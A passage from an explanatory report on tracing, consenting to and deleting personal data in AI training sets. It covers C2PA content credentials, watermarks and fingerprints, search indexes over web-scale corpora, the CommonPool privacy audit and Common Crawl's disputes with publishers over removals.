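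Certificates also expire. According to an older version of the C2PA specification, a camera's manifest would "remain valid indefinitely", but a signed image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme that validated in January 2025 failed validation a year later, although the file had not changed. Version 2.3 adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions, but version 2.4 (April 2026) addressed none of their remaining concerns.

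A developer that has to prove which terms applied when it copied a file would do better to rely on its own crawl log than on the date in the file's manifest.

### Training and identity assertions

Early versions of the C2PA standard included an assertion about AI training and data mining. C2PA removed it in version 2.0, and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) took it over. The group is now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which announced version 1.1 of the group's specifications in *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG*.

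CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* has separate entries for data mining, for AI training in general, for training generative models, and for inference, which means giving the file to a finished model as input. The signer can mark each use as "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained", and can explain a constraint in free text. If the friend were happy for a chatbot to describe the photo but did not want anyone to train an image generator on it, the manifest might contain these lines:

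```
"cawg.ai_inference": { "use": "allowed" }
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
```

The same entries began with "c2pa." before the move, so software that looks only for the new labels will miss opt-outs in older files.

The manifest still does not identify the friend. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the company whose hardware or software made the manifest. Naming a person or organisation and describing their role requires a separate identity assertion. The Content Authenticity Initiative's free software supports two kinds of identity assertion. A newspaper can sign with its own certificate, and an individual can rely on an aggregator, a third party that collects and checks evidence of their identity.

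An aggregator's signature is only as trustworthy as the aggregator. Anyone can create an identifier and issue credentials under it, so the software treats every issuer as untrusted unless it is on an approved list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*.

### From the camera to the dataset

The friend uploads the signed photo to a photo-sharing site. An ordinary upload often removes C2PA information, although *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) described it as difficult to remove.

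For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a content credential and posted it to eight large social platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube told users that the video might not be real, in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on the coalition's steering committee.

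The news site Indicator later ran a larger test with more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October. But these figures measure only labels, and a platform can read a credential, add a label and still discard the credential before anyone downloads the file. Users can also lose the data by accident. In another Indicator test, saving a video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata.

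From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain certain provenance data and digital signatures where technically feasible, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026). The requirement applies to data about the device or AI system that made a file. It is unclear whether it also applies to a photographer's statement about AI training.

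A crawler will rarely find a credential on other kinds of site either. The best available count is of news publishers' photographs, which the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, samples every month. In the 1 November run of IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 publishers had a C2PA manifest. The share was 0.09% in May, though the earlier runs covered fewer publishers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the web as a whole.

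IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives more detail for July, when 15 of 6,845 images had a manifest. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was on an image altered after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of a site's files close to its readers, recompresses the image. OpenAI signed six of the images, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker signed any.

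The training assertion is even rarer. IPTC (2025) advises publishers to add it to their signed images and videos, alongside measures such as robots.txt. IPTC was the only one of the 502 publishers in its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* that had done so.

Even if a website keeps an image's credential, a dataset may omit it. LAION-5B, for example, did not include the image files. A developer that downloads the images receives whatever credentials the hosts have kept, but training software usually resizes the images and gives the model only the pixels. Even if the software copies the manifest across, the resized image no longer matches the hash.

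There seems to be no public evidence that any developer's training pipeline reads the training assertion. Even the Apertus team, which made an unusual effort to honour opt-outs, filtered its image data by website domain. Many developers want to keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data, which gives them a reason to start reading credentials, since a manifest signed by OpenAI makes such a picture easy to recognise. Software that opens the manifest for that purpose could also check the training assertion with little extra work.

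### Can a developer recover a stripped credential?

C2PA allows "soft bindings" as a backup for files that lose their manifests. These are identifiers that depend on what the picture looks like rather than on its exact bytes. One kind is an invisible watermark, a code hidden in the pixels. The other is a fingerprint, such as a perceptual hash, which software compares with those in a registry.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes how the two can work together. Software reads the watermark's code and looks it up in a ledger to find the address of the stored manifest. It then compares the picture with a fingerprint in that manifest, in case someone has copied the watermark onto a different image. For the wedding photo, this would work only if the phone or an app had added the watermark and stored the manifest online before the friend shared the picture.

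*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested both methods on copies altered by software. The changes to the fingerprinted images included compression, cropping, rotation and simulated screenshots, but not real uploads to social platforms. TrustMark and PixelSeal, in the table, are freely available watermarks.

| Measure | Result |
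|---|---|
| TrustMark at default strength: exact code recovered after routine JPEG compression | 100% of images |
| PixelSeal at a fainter setting: exact code recovered after the same compression | 32% of images |
| TrustMark variants: code reported in an image that had none | 5.9% to 15.3% of images |
| Best fingerprint: altered copy matched to its original | 75.5% of copies |
| Best fingerprint with a permissive licence: altered copy matched to its original | 65.0% of copies |

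In a separate test of watermarking and fingerprinting on the same altered images, at least one method succeeded for 69% of copies. The two methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

Watermarks hold up well under compression but poorly under heavy cropping. When the researchers kept only the central quarter of the picture's area, the code in every TrustMark variant became unreadable. Cropping the wedding photo to Odile's face would probably destroy a watermark of this type.

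To avoid false alarms, Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that a validator check for the expected code. A crawler cannot do this because the pictures it downloads have not been identified in advance. It would have to look up whatever code the software returned, though many false codes would probably match nothing in the registry.

False matches are a more serious problem for fingerprints at web scale. The researchers set the matching threshold so that a picture would falsely match any one registered image with a probability of one in ten million. Their registry held 98,985 images, so about one in every hundred unregistered pictures would produce a false match. With a billion images in the registry, each unregistered picture would falsely match about a hundred of them on average. Returning to one false match per hundred pictures would require a rate of one in a hundred billion, a thousand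 times lower than the lowest rate the benchmark could measure. Near-identical product photos caused most of the false matches, so a registry of family photos might produce fewer, but probably still too many.

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot give high-confidence results. They recommend that public validators consider showing a recovered manifest only if its hash matches the file exactly. Under that rule, a validator would not show the manifest for a picture that a platform has compressed, even if the watermark leads to the right one.

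A developer checking for opt-outs can accept weaker evidence than a newsroom checking whether a picture is genuine. If the developer wrongly matches a photo to a manifest containing an opt-out, it loses one photo out of billions. It should require much stronger evidence before relying on a manifest that contains permission to train, since a false match would mean using permission given for a different photo.

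### Who decides about the wedding photo?

Even if every platform kept the credential and every developer read it, Odile would have no say in it. The phone's maker signs the manifest, and the friend can add an identity assertion and choose whether to allow training, but CAWG's assertions have no field for the people in a picture to agree or refuse.

If the friend opts out, Odile benefits only by luck. If the friend marks the photo as "allowed", a developer still has only the photographer's permission. The friend could instead choose "constrained" and add a note that the guests had not consented. But the note is free text, so software would need standard wording or a language model to act on it.

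Odile also can't correct the copies already online. If she asked the friend to sign a new version that refuses training, those copies would still have the old assertion or, more often, none.

### The privacy cost

A content credential that names people can expose them. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from a report by WITNESS, a human rights group. A documentary filmmaker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and she entered them without much thought. The software supports C2PA, so the footage might reveal who she is.

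C2PA responds that creators and publishers control what a manifest contains. The standard supports this insofar as identity assertions are optional. But control is of limited use to someone who does not know that her software fills in the fields. Software makers could reduce the danger by leaving identity out unless the user asks for it each time she exports a file.

The standard also lets devices exclude some data from the hash so that people can remove it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro does this with GPS location. But Golaszewski and colleagues showed that anyone can insert a false location without breaking the signature. They suggest adding signatures that would let people remove the data without leaving it open to forgery.

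The images and descriptions stored in the manifest pose a different risk to people in the picture. If the friend crops Odile out before posting the photo, a thumbnail of the original may still show her, unless the editing software removes it. Anyone who can read the manifest can also read the fingerprint, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct recognisable pictures from several common types of fingerprint.

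The benefits of a signed name probably outweigh these drawbacks for newspapers and professional photographers, whose names usually appear beside their pictures anyway, but probably not for private individuals, at least while no developer is known to read the training assertion. The friend can stay anonymous and still include an opt-out, because the assertion's format does not require a name.

The friend could also write Odile's name in the photo's caption. A developer could then find the photo with a text search instead of comparing faces, but so could anyone else with a copy. Odile might reasonably prefer to stay unnamed, even if that makes the photo harder to remove.

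## Finding one person's data in a web-scale dataset

A developer with no provenance records can still search the text for Odile's name, or the pictures for her face, without knowing who wrote, uploaded or hosted anything. This makes content search the main alternative to provenance records. Unlike a list of authors, it can find documents about a person as well as documents she wrote. But many people share a name, and some documents about a person contain nothing she would think to search for.

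### Exact-text indexes

Reading a whole dataset for every request would be slow, so search tools use an index. The usual kind is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of "Odile Ferrand" are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the software looks at the middle of the list, works out whether the name comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the remaining half. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

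*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that applies this method to 5 trillion tokens of public training data. The engine took under 20 milliseconds on average to count the occurrences of a phrase in a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens. But a suffix array is several times as large as the text. Storing an index of the whole internet with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

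In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text by using an FM-index, which compresses the text but keeps it searchable. They indexed 83 terabytes, including seven Common Crawl archives from 2025, in the equivalent of 99 days on one machine, and opened a website where anyone can search the result. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Their index is about 7% of the size of a suffix array, so if cost is proportional to size, the Allen School's $500,000 would fall to about $35,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

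Smaller collections cost even less to search. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an index of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl has collected since 2016. The index's public version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with an external hard drive. Each article keeps its source URL and, where the software could extract it, its author.

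OLMoTrace works in the other direction, starting from something a model has written. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It finds the longest word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows documents that contain them. For most documents from the main stage of training, users can also see the original URL. If OLMo produced a sentence about Odile and the car park, she could check whether the same words occur in its training data and on which page.

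Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. OLMoTrace also retrieves at most ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more, so it cannot supply the complete list needed for deletion.

| Tool | What it searches | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | Under 20 milliseconds to count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens |
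| Infini-gram mini | 83 terabytes of text | Up to 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase, up to 2 seconds to retrieve a snippet |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents | 4.5 seconds on average for one model answer |
| Graz news index | 1.36 billion articles | Milliseconds, or a few seconds after an idle spell |

All of these are far faster than a developer needs, since the GDPR allows a month to respond. The more serious limitation is that the indexes match text exactly. Xu and colleagues' index is also case-sensitive, so a search for "Odile Ferrand" would miss "ODILE FERRAND" as well as "Ferrand, Odile" and "Mme Ferrand". The developer can search for each version separately in under a second, but someone has to think of every version.

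Xu and colleagues also say that their index cannot practically find documents that contain two separate phrases, such as a name and an employer, whereas the original infini-gram can. This hardly matters for an individual's request, because a developer can retrieve every document that contains the name and then check those for the employer. The longest time they report for retrieving 3,000 bytes is 4.5 seconds. At that rate, retrieving 5,000 documents of that length would take about six hours.

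### Searching for altered text

Exact matching works badly on long passages that somebody has edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. The new names had split each passage into short fragments that also appeared in many other documents. The same would happen to Odile's forum posts if a developer replaced every username with a random pseudonym.

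*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for changed, added and missing words. It compares words by their embeddings, so a search for "gold medal" can also return "bronze medals", which scores about 0.62, where an exact match scores 1. The number of possible variants grows very quickly with phrase length, so the software builds them up word by word and discards any that do not occur in the dataset. In 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took no more than 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes.

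This would help Odile if she remembered roughly what she had written about her knee. It works less well for names, because the words closest to "Odile" are probably other French first names, so a search for her could return documents about Élodie Ferrand instead.

Near-duplicate matching is more promising when the requester has a text to compare. The software cuts the text into short, overlapping pieces and measures how many also occur in another document. Xu and colleagues used a version of this to check whether test questions for AI models had leaked onto the web. They cut each question into 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and counted a question as present if at least 80% of its pieces occurred somewhere in the dataset. A language model then sorted the matches and classified between 1% and 3% of them as unrelated documents.

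The broker copied most of Odile's words from her practice website, so if she submitted the website's text, the same technique could lead the developer to the broker's profile, even though she has never seen it. The technique also partly answers Moerel's objection that extraction and filtering change a document too much to match. Removing the menus and footer from a page leaves most 50-character pieces of the main text intact. A full rewrite by a language model would not leave them intact, but it may still contain her name.

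These tools were built for other purposes, mostly research on models and their training data. Hohensinner and colleagues found that the research they surveyed seldom deals with privacy. There also seems to be no published test of how reliably any of these tools finds one private individual's data.

### Detectors and the CommonPool audit

A detector of personal information searches for kinds of data rather than for a particular person. It can detect card numbers by their format, but it needs context to distinguish the name "Rose" from the flower. The most detailed evidence on what such detectors find at web scale comes from *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of CommonPool.

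CommonPool is a table of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions, drawn from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the table or its smaller versions over 2 million times. CommonPool's creators ran a tool that marks faces, and the download script blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off.

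In April 2025, Hong and colleagues examined a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the total. They ran Presidio, Microsoft's personal-information detector, on the captions and on text extracted from the images. The table gives some of the counts for the sample.

| What Presidio flagged | In captions | In text inside images |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
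| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical details | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government identity numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial account numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Many of these were false alarms. Presidio flagged random strings of digits as account numbers, for example, so the researchers used it only to choose what to inspect by eye. They confirmed images of credit cards (some with the security code), driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, but did not estimate how many such images the whole dataset contains.

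The researchers who audited CommonPool estimated how many of its résumés could be matched to a real person online. A keyword search of a sample containing one thousandth of the dataset returned 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers discarded anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a profile or news report only if it shared at least three details with the résumé, such as job title, city and graduation year. This confirmed 168 résumés. The best estimate for the whole dataset is therefore 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The audit's headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of that range.

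The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search must have missed some résumés and the online check excluded people with no public profile, who may have the most reason to object. Some résumés also gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or contact details for referees.

The estimate for faces came from a separate random sample of 100,000 images. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, and picked out the 1,445 images where it found a face and CommonPool's tool had not. They checked these by hand and found that 854 contained real human faces, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. A rate of 854 in 100,000 gives about 109 million such images across the full dataset, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

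This estimate is a lower bound in one respect, because Rekognition misses faces too. The estimate also leaves out photos in which the first tool found only some of the faces, which could easily happen at a wedding. But most of the missed faces occupied less than 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise. About a fifth of the images were no longer available in April 2025, so anyone who downloaded the dataset then probably received fewer images than the estimate implies.

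The audit shows that a detector can reveal how much personal information a dataset contains, but not whether any of it is Odile's. To find that out, the developer must also search for her name, and the search can miss text inside images. The best of four text-recognition tools that the researchers compared recognised 68% of the words in 100 test images. If it missed words independently, it would read both "Odile" and "Ferrand" correctly less than half the time.

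### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of returned documents that are about the requester. Recall is the share of all documents about her that the search returns.

In an invented example, a woman's name occurs in 5,000 documents, of which 400 are about her and 4,600 are about other people with the same name. She also tells the developer where she works.

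| Search | Documents returned | About her | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 100% |
| Name and employer | 300 | 250 | 83% | 62.5% |

Adding the employer removes nearly all the namesakes, but it also loses 150 documents about her. These might be race results, or news stories from before she took the job. Other details, such as her town and profession, could recover some of them. The developer could also have staff or a language model read the remaining 4,700 documents and pick out the ones that fit her.

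The name search has perfect recall only because the example includes no documents about her that omit her name. If another 100 documents identified her some other way, such as by a username, the name search's recall would fall to 80% and the narrower search's to 50%. A developer cannot calculate recall for a real request because it does not know how many documents it has missed.

How much precision a request needs depends on what the developer does with the results. If the person making the request wants a copy of her data, every wrong document may disclose somebody else's personal data to her. If she wants to be left out of the next training run, the developer loses only a little text for each wrong document. But deleting all 5,000 documents would still mean an over-deletion ratio of 12.5, and the ratio would be much higher for a very common name.

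### What a URL changes

Searching by URL avoids the problem of namesakes. If the developer kept the URLs of its documents, it can look up the one the requester supplies and find that page immediately, even if the page doesn't contain her name. Precision is close to 100%, but recall depends on how many of the relevant URLs she knows.

A person may know very few of the web addresses where her data appears. The addresses of the 168 confirmed résumés in CommonPool included 54 on bing.net and 53 on pinimg.com, which host images for Bing and Pinterest. Someone who supplied the address of her own website would probably not have found these copies. Hong and colleagues also traced an image of a document with a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool had taken the image from a different hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed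 it from the dataset.

A URL can help even if the developer discarded its own list of URLs. Staff can open the page, or an archived copy if the page has changed, and search the dataset for its text. For Odile's practice website, this search would find her own page and, through near-duplicate matching, the broker's copy. If the dataset still has URLs, the developer can then tell her where the copy came from.

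Content search is more useful alongside provenance records than as a replacement for them. It can find a document that has no provenance record, but it cannot show when the crawler collected the document or what terms applied.

### Face matching

Text search is of little use for finding a photo without a caption. The alternative is face matching, which needs a picture of the requester. Software first detects the faces in the dataset, then computes an embedding of each one and compares it with the embedding of the requester's face. The embeddings are designed to be similar for two pictures of the same person.

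The CommonPool audit tested only face detection, but it gives an idea of the scale. The two tools found faces in 19% and 25% of the sampled images, which would mean roughly 2.4 to 3.2 billion images in the full dataset. If the matching software mistook one stranger in a million for Odile (an invented rate), her search would return at least 2,400 pictures of other people and perhaps one of her. Stricter settings would return fewer strangers but make the software more likely to miss her, especially if her face was small or turned away.

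Blurring also interferes with this search, making it harder for both strangers and Odile herself to find her in the dataset. It doesn't hide everything, because captions often remain. Hong and colleagues found 142 samples that included a full name alongside the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, but the blurring tool had marked faces in only 119 of the 139.

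A developer could also search the images' metadata for photos taken at the wedding venue on the right day, since cameras can record a picture's date and coordinates and CommonPool's download software saves them. But location tags are rare and often incomplete. Based on the audit's figures, only about 0.3% of the downloaded images had precise coordinates.

### Searching for Odile's five items

| Item | Search most likely to find it | When it would fail |
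|---|---|---|
| Her own site | Its URL or its text | The filters removed the page, or the text has changed completely |
| Forum account | "saltmarsh9", or a sentence she remembers | The developer replaced usernames and she remembers nothing she wrote |
| Wedding photo | A copy of the photo, or her face | She has no copy and her face is blurred or too small |
| News article | Her name with "car park" in French | The article spells her name differently |
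| Broker's profile | Text from her own site, or her old address | The broker rewrote the text and changed the address |

Content search works best for the news article. A text search would find it in seconds, even if the developer had lost its URL and Odile did not know it existed. A record of authors would list only the journalist. The mention of the car park also distinguishes her from anyone else with the same name.

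The wedding photo is the opposite case, because its caption does not name her. If the developer has kept a record of the photo's address, it can find the photo from a link that she or her friend supplies, without analysing anyone's face. If nobody has the link or the file, face matching may be the only way to find it.

Her forum username, "saltmarsh9", is so distinctive that almost every match would be hers, if the dataset still contains it. But searching for it would also link her pseudonymous post about her knee to the name on her request.

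### Is a search index a surveillance tool?

An index that lets Odile find her own data would also let an employer, a stalker or the police find it. Hong and colleagues explain this through "practical obscurity", the idea that people keep some privacy when technically public information about them is scattered and hard to find, and lose it when that information is gathered in one place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in training data easier to expose.

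The creators of LAION-5B offered a public search tool so people could find their own images and ask for removal. One person discovered their own medical records in the dataset through such a search, although a LAION author replied that the site hosting the images was responsible for them. But Hong and colleagues point out that anyone could use the tool to gather information about others.

Search engines already let people look up names, but a dataset index can add to the risk because the dataset may keep things that have since disappeared from the web. In the CommonPool sample, 21% of the image addresses no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the site refused access. The captions were still in the dataset, so a search could turn up the name of someone who had since deleted the photo or put it behind a login. Face indexes are even more dangerous. Clearview AI scraped photos from social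 media to build a face-recognition database, and regulators fined the company millions for breaking data protection law.

Hong and colleagues suggest additional filtering, encryption and access controls for companies that hold a dataset like CommonPool. The University of Graz answers some requests for its news data only from the campus network, though it does this to follow cybersecurity rules, not out of concern for the people in the articles. A developer could also keep its index private, have trained staff run the searches, log every query and verify the requester's identity before releasing any documents. Searching for a text or URL that the requester already has is safer than searching for a name, because it reveals less new information.

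A developer may not need a permanent index, and it can argue under Article 11 against building one just to answer requests. An index returns results in seconds, but a developer with a month to respond could collect requests for a week or two, then search for all the names and phrases in a single pass through the text. Standard software has been able to do this for decades. Xu and colleagues' disks could read 1,200 megabytes per second, so one pass through their 83 terabytes would take about 19 hours, assuming the processors kept up. The developer could still search for anyone it liked, but there would be no ready-made index for someone else to steal.

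A single pass is less of a safeguard when searching for faces, because the software would still have to measure everyone's face, even if it deleted each measurement immediately. If Odile's friend still has the wedding photo, it would be less intrusive to compare that file with the images in the dataset and have someone check the closest matches.

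## Deleting data from archives and downstream copies

Once a person's data has been found, the organisation that holds it has to delete it, and so does everyone who has taken a copy. Common Crawl should be able to remove pages from its own archive fairly easily, because it records the URL and date of every page it collects, but news publishers have been trying since 2023 to get their articles out.

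### How the archive stores a page

Common Crawl keeps pages in WARC (Web ARChive) files, the standard format among libraries and web archivists. A WARC file is a series of records joined end to end. The record for Odile's home page would begin with a header containing the URL, the time of the visit, the record's length and a hash of the content, followed by the page as her server sent it. A separate index lists the file, starting position and length of each URL's record, so software can fetch one page without reading the rest of the file.

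Common Crawl collected 2.10 billion pages in June 2026. A monthly crawl fills about 100,000 WARC files, so each file holds roughly 21,000 pages. To delete one page, Common Crawl's engineers would have to write a new file without that record and correct thousands of index entries, because every later record would start earlier than the index says. Overwriting the record with filler of the same length would leave the positions unchanged, but the engineers would still have to upload a complete replacement file to Amazon's storage service, which hosts the archive. Common Crawl also publishes the extracted text of each page in a second set of files, called WET, which would need the same treatment.

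The work of deleting pages from an archive depends on how many files contain them. Suppose Odile's site has five pages and Common Crawl captured all five in each of 50 crawls. They would occupy at most 250 WARC files of about a gigabyte each, which is very little for an organisation that manages petabytes. A newspaper with millions of articles has pages in a large share of the files, so removing them means rewriting much of the archive. If Common Crawl had to do that for one newspaper, it could remove other people's pages in the same pass with little extra work.

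An archive's owner can choose to replace a published file, however inconvenient that is. There are good reasons to leave files alone, since researchers cite particular crawls and want others to be able to repeat their work on identical data.

### Hiding a page and erasing it

Common Crawl usually responds to a removal request by leaving the page out of later crawls and hiding its entry in the public index. The table compares these measures with rewriting the archive.

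| Copy of the page | Excluding it from later crawls | Hiding its index entry | Rewriting the WARC and WET files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future crawls | Prevents new copies | No effect | No effect |
| Files from past crawls | Stays | Stays, but is harder to look up | Removed |
| Datasets already built from past crawls | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Hiding the entry makes little difference to AI training, because people who build training datasets normally process the crawl's files in bulk and don't need to look up single pages. Each crawl comes with lists of all its files, and users can get the download addresses just by adding a prefix to each line, as Foppiano (2026) explains in announcing the June crawl.

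Some people look up single pages to find out whether the archive includes them, so that they can ask a developer about a specific address. If Common Crawl hides the entry for Odile's site but keeps the page, she loses the provenance record while developers keep the data, which arguably leaves her worse off than if she had never asked.

Developers can still filter the files because each record's header contains the URL. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing its opt-out registry to alert users who did not know about the legal requests it had received, but it leaves the filtering to them.

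### The dispute over publishers' articles

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, which PPC Land describes in detail. Reisner searched Common Crawl's archive for articles that publishers had asked it to remove. The New York Times had sent its request in July 2023 and said in November 2023 that it was pleased Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner found many of the newspaper's articles still there. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, sent its request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's attorney told it that about 50% of its members' content was gone. Other publishers were told that 50%, then 70%, then 80% of their content was gone.

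Reisner also checked the modification times of the content files and found none that appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl adds new files every month, so presumably nobody had rewritten the existing ones. The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained New York Times articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced similar false results for some crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its content was gone.

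Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, told Reisner that the foundation was making "an earnest effort" but that nobody could delete anything from the file format. He did not explain where the percentages came from. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply published the same day, Skrenta (2025) denied that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. He wrote that it cannot edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity", so it filters later crawls and makes the affected URLs inaccessible through its public tools. He added that a "no captures" result reflects how the index is generated, not what the archive stores.

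The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Skrenta's explanation implies that the old files still contain the articles, which is Reisner's main finding, and he does not deny that the search results differ from the files' contents. Skrenta and Reisner disagree about whether hiding a page counts as complying with a removal request, and whether Common Crawl misled the people who asked. The percentages are the hardest evidence for Common Crawl to explain on the second question. They would make sense if they referred to hidden index entries, but a publisher told that half its content has been "removed" probably wouldn't read them that way. Skrenta's reply doesn't mention the percentages or the file dates.

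The two also disagree about paywalls. Skrenta says the crawler never goes behind them. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*, Reisner accepts that it does not log in, but points out that many news sites send the full article first and rely on browser code to hide it. The crawler does not run that code. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on what counts as a paywall.

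On the day Skrenta said the files could not be edited, the anti-piracy foundation BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing over two million Dutch news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. Either Common Crawl only hid these articles too, or it can rewrite its files when it has to. Nobody seems to have published a check of the files.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In the letter, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), the association complained that some members had waited more than two and a half years for a removal. It asked Common Crawl to delete content swiftly on request, ban AI uses in its terms, and warn users of the registry not to use the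 listed sites' content without permission. It also pointed to Common Crawl's terms of use, which reserve the right to remove crawled content "at any time and for any reason". That clause doesn't make deletion technically easy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the archive cannot be changed.

Another trade body, Digital Content Next, followed in June with a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop scraping, keeping or sharing its members' protected content and remove what it already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The trade body's lawyers said that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then claimed after long delays that the cost of fixing technical problems prevented it. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment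 on the letter, and Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* noted that Common Crawl had not said how it would respond.

The publishers have achieved at least the easier part, getting sites listed in the registry, which by June included more than 900 news sites from the News/Media Alliance. But between then and late November, Common Crawl announced five more monthly crawls on its blog and no removal of archived content. During 2026 the foundation also began copying parts of its archive to Hugging Face as an experiment, so a proper deletion would now have to cover those copies too.

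These are copyright disputes, but the outcome affects the people in the articles. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* lists the Alliance de la Presse d'Information Générale, a French newspaper association, among the groups that had already asked for removals. If Odile's regional newspaper is a member, the article about the car park may be among the pages in dispute. Her own request under the GDPR would get the same technical answer, and she would have no trade association to pursue it for her.

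### Datasets that contain only links

A dataset that lists image addresses is much easier to correct than a web archive. Its publisher can delete a row and release a new version. The website that hosts an image can also take it down, which prevents future downloads from that address. If Odile's friend deletes the wedding photo from the photo-sharing site, nobody can download it through any such dataset afterward, unless another site has a copy.

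In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, one such list, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that had published the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. LAION compared its data with hashes of known addresses and images supplied by child-protection organisations, so its staff did not need to look at the pictures.

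LAION also suggested that people who already had the old version compare it with the new one and drop every link that the new one lacked. Publishing just the 2,236 deleted links would have given people a directory of illegal images. The comparison did not single out those links because the new version also lacked a much larger number of harmless ones.

This only works for people who hear about the new version, choose to act and still have the image links. A developer that downloaded the images and kept them under serial numbers can't match them to a list of links. LAION had no way to find out what users had done with their copies. Developers had also already trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on subsets of the data.

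### Withdrawn face datasets that stayed in use

Researchers had met the same problem with face recognition. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. Two of the datasets had been taken offline in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about ten million photos of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web, and DukeMTMC, which contained footage of more than 2,700 people walking across Duke University's campus.

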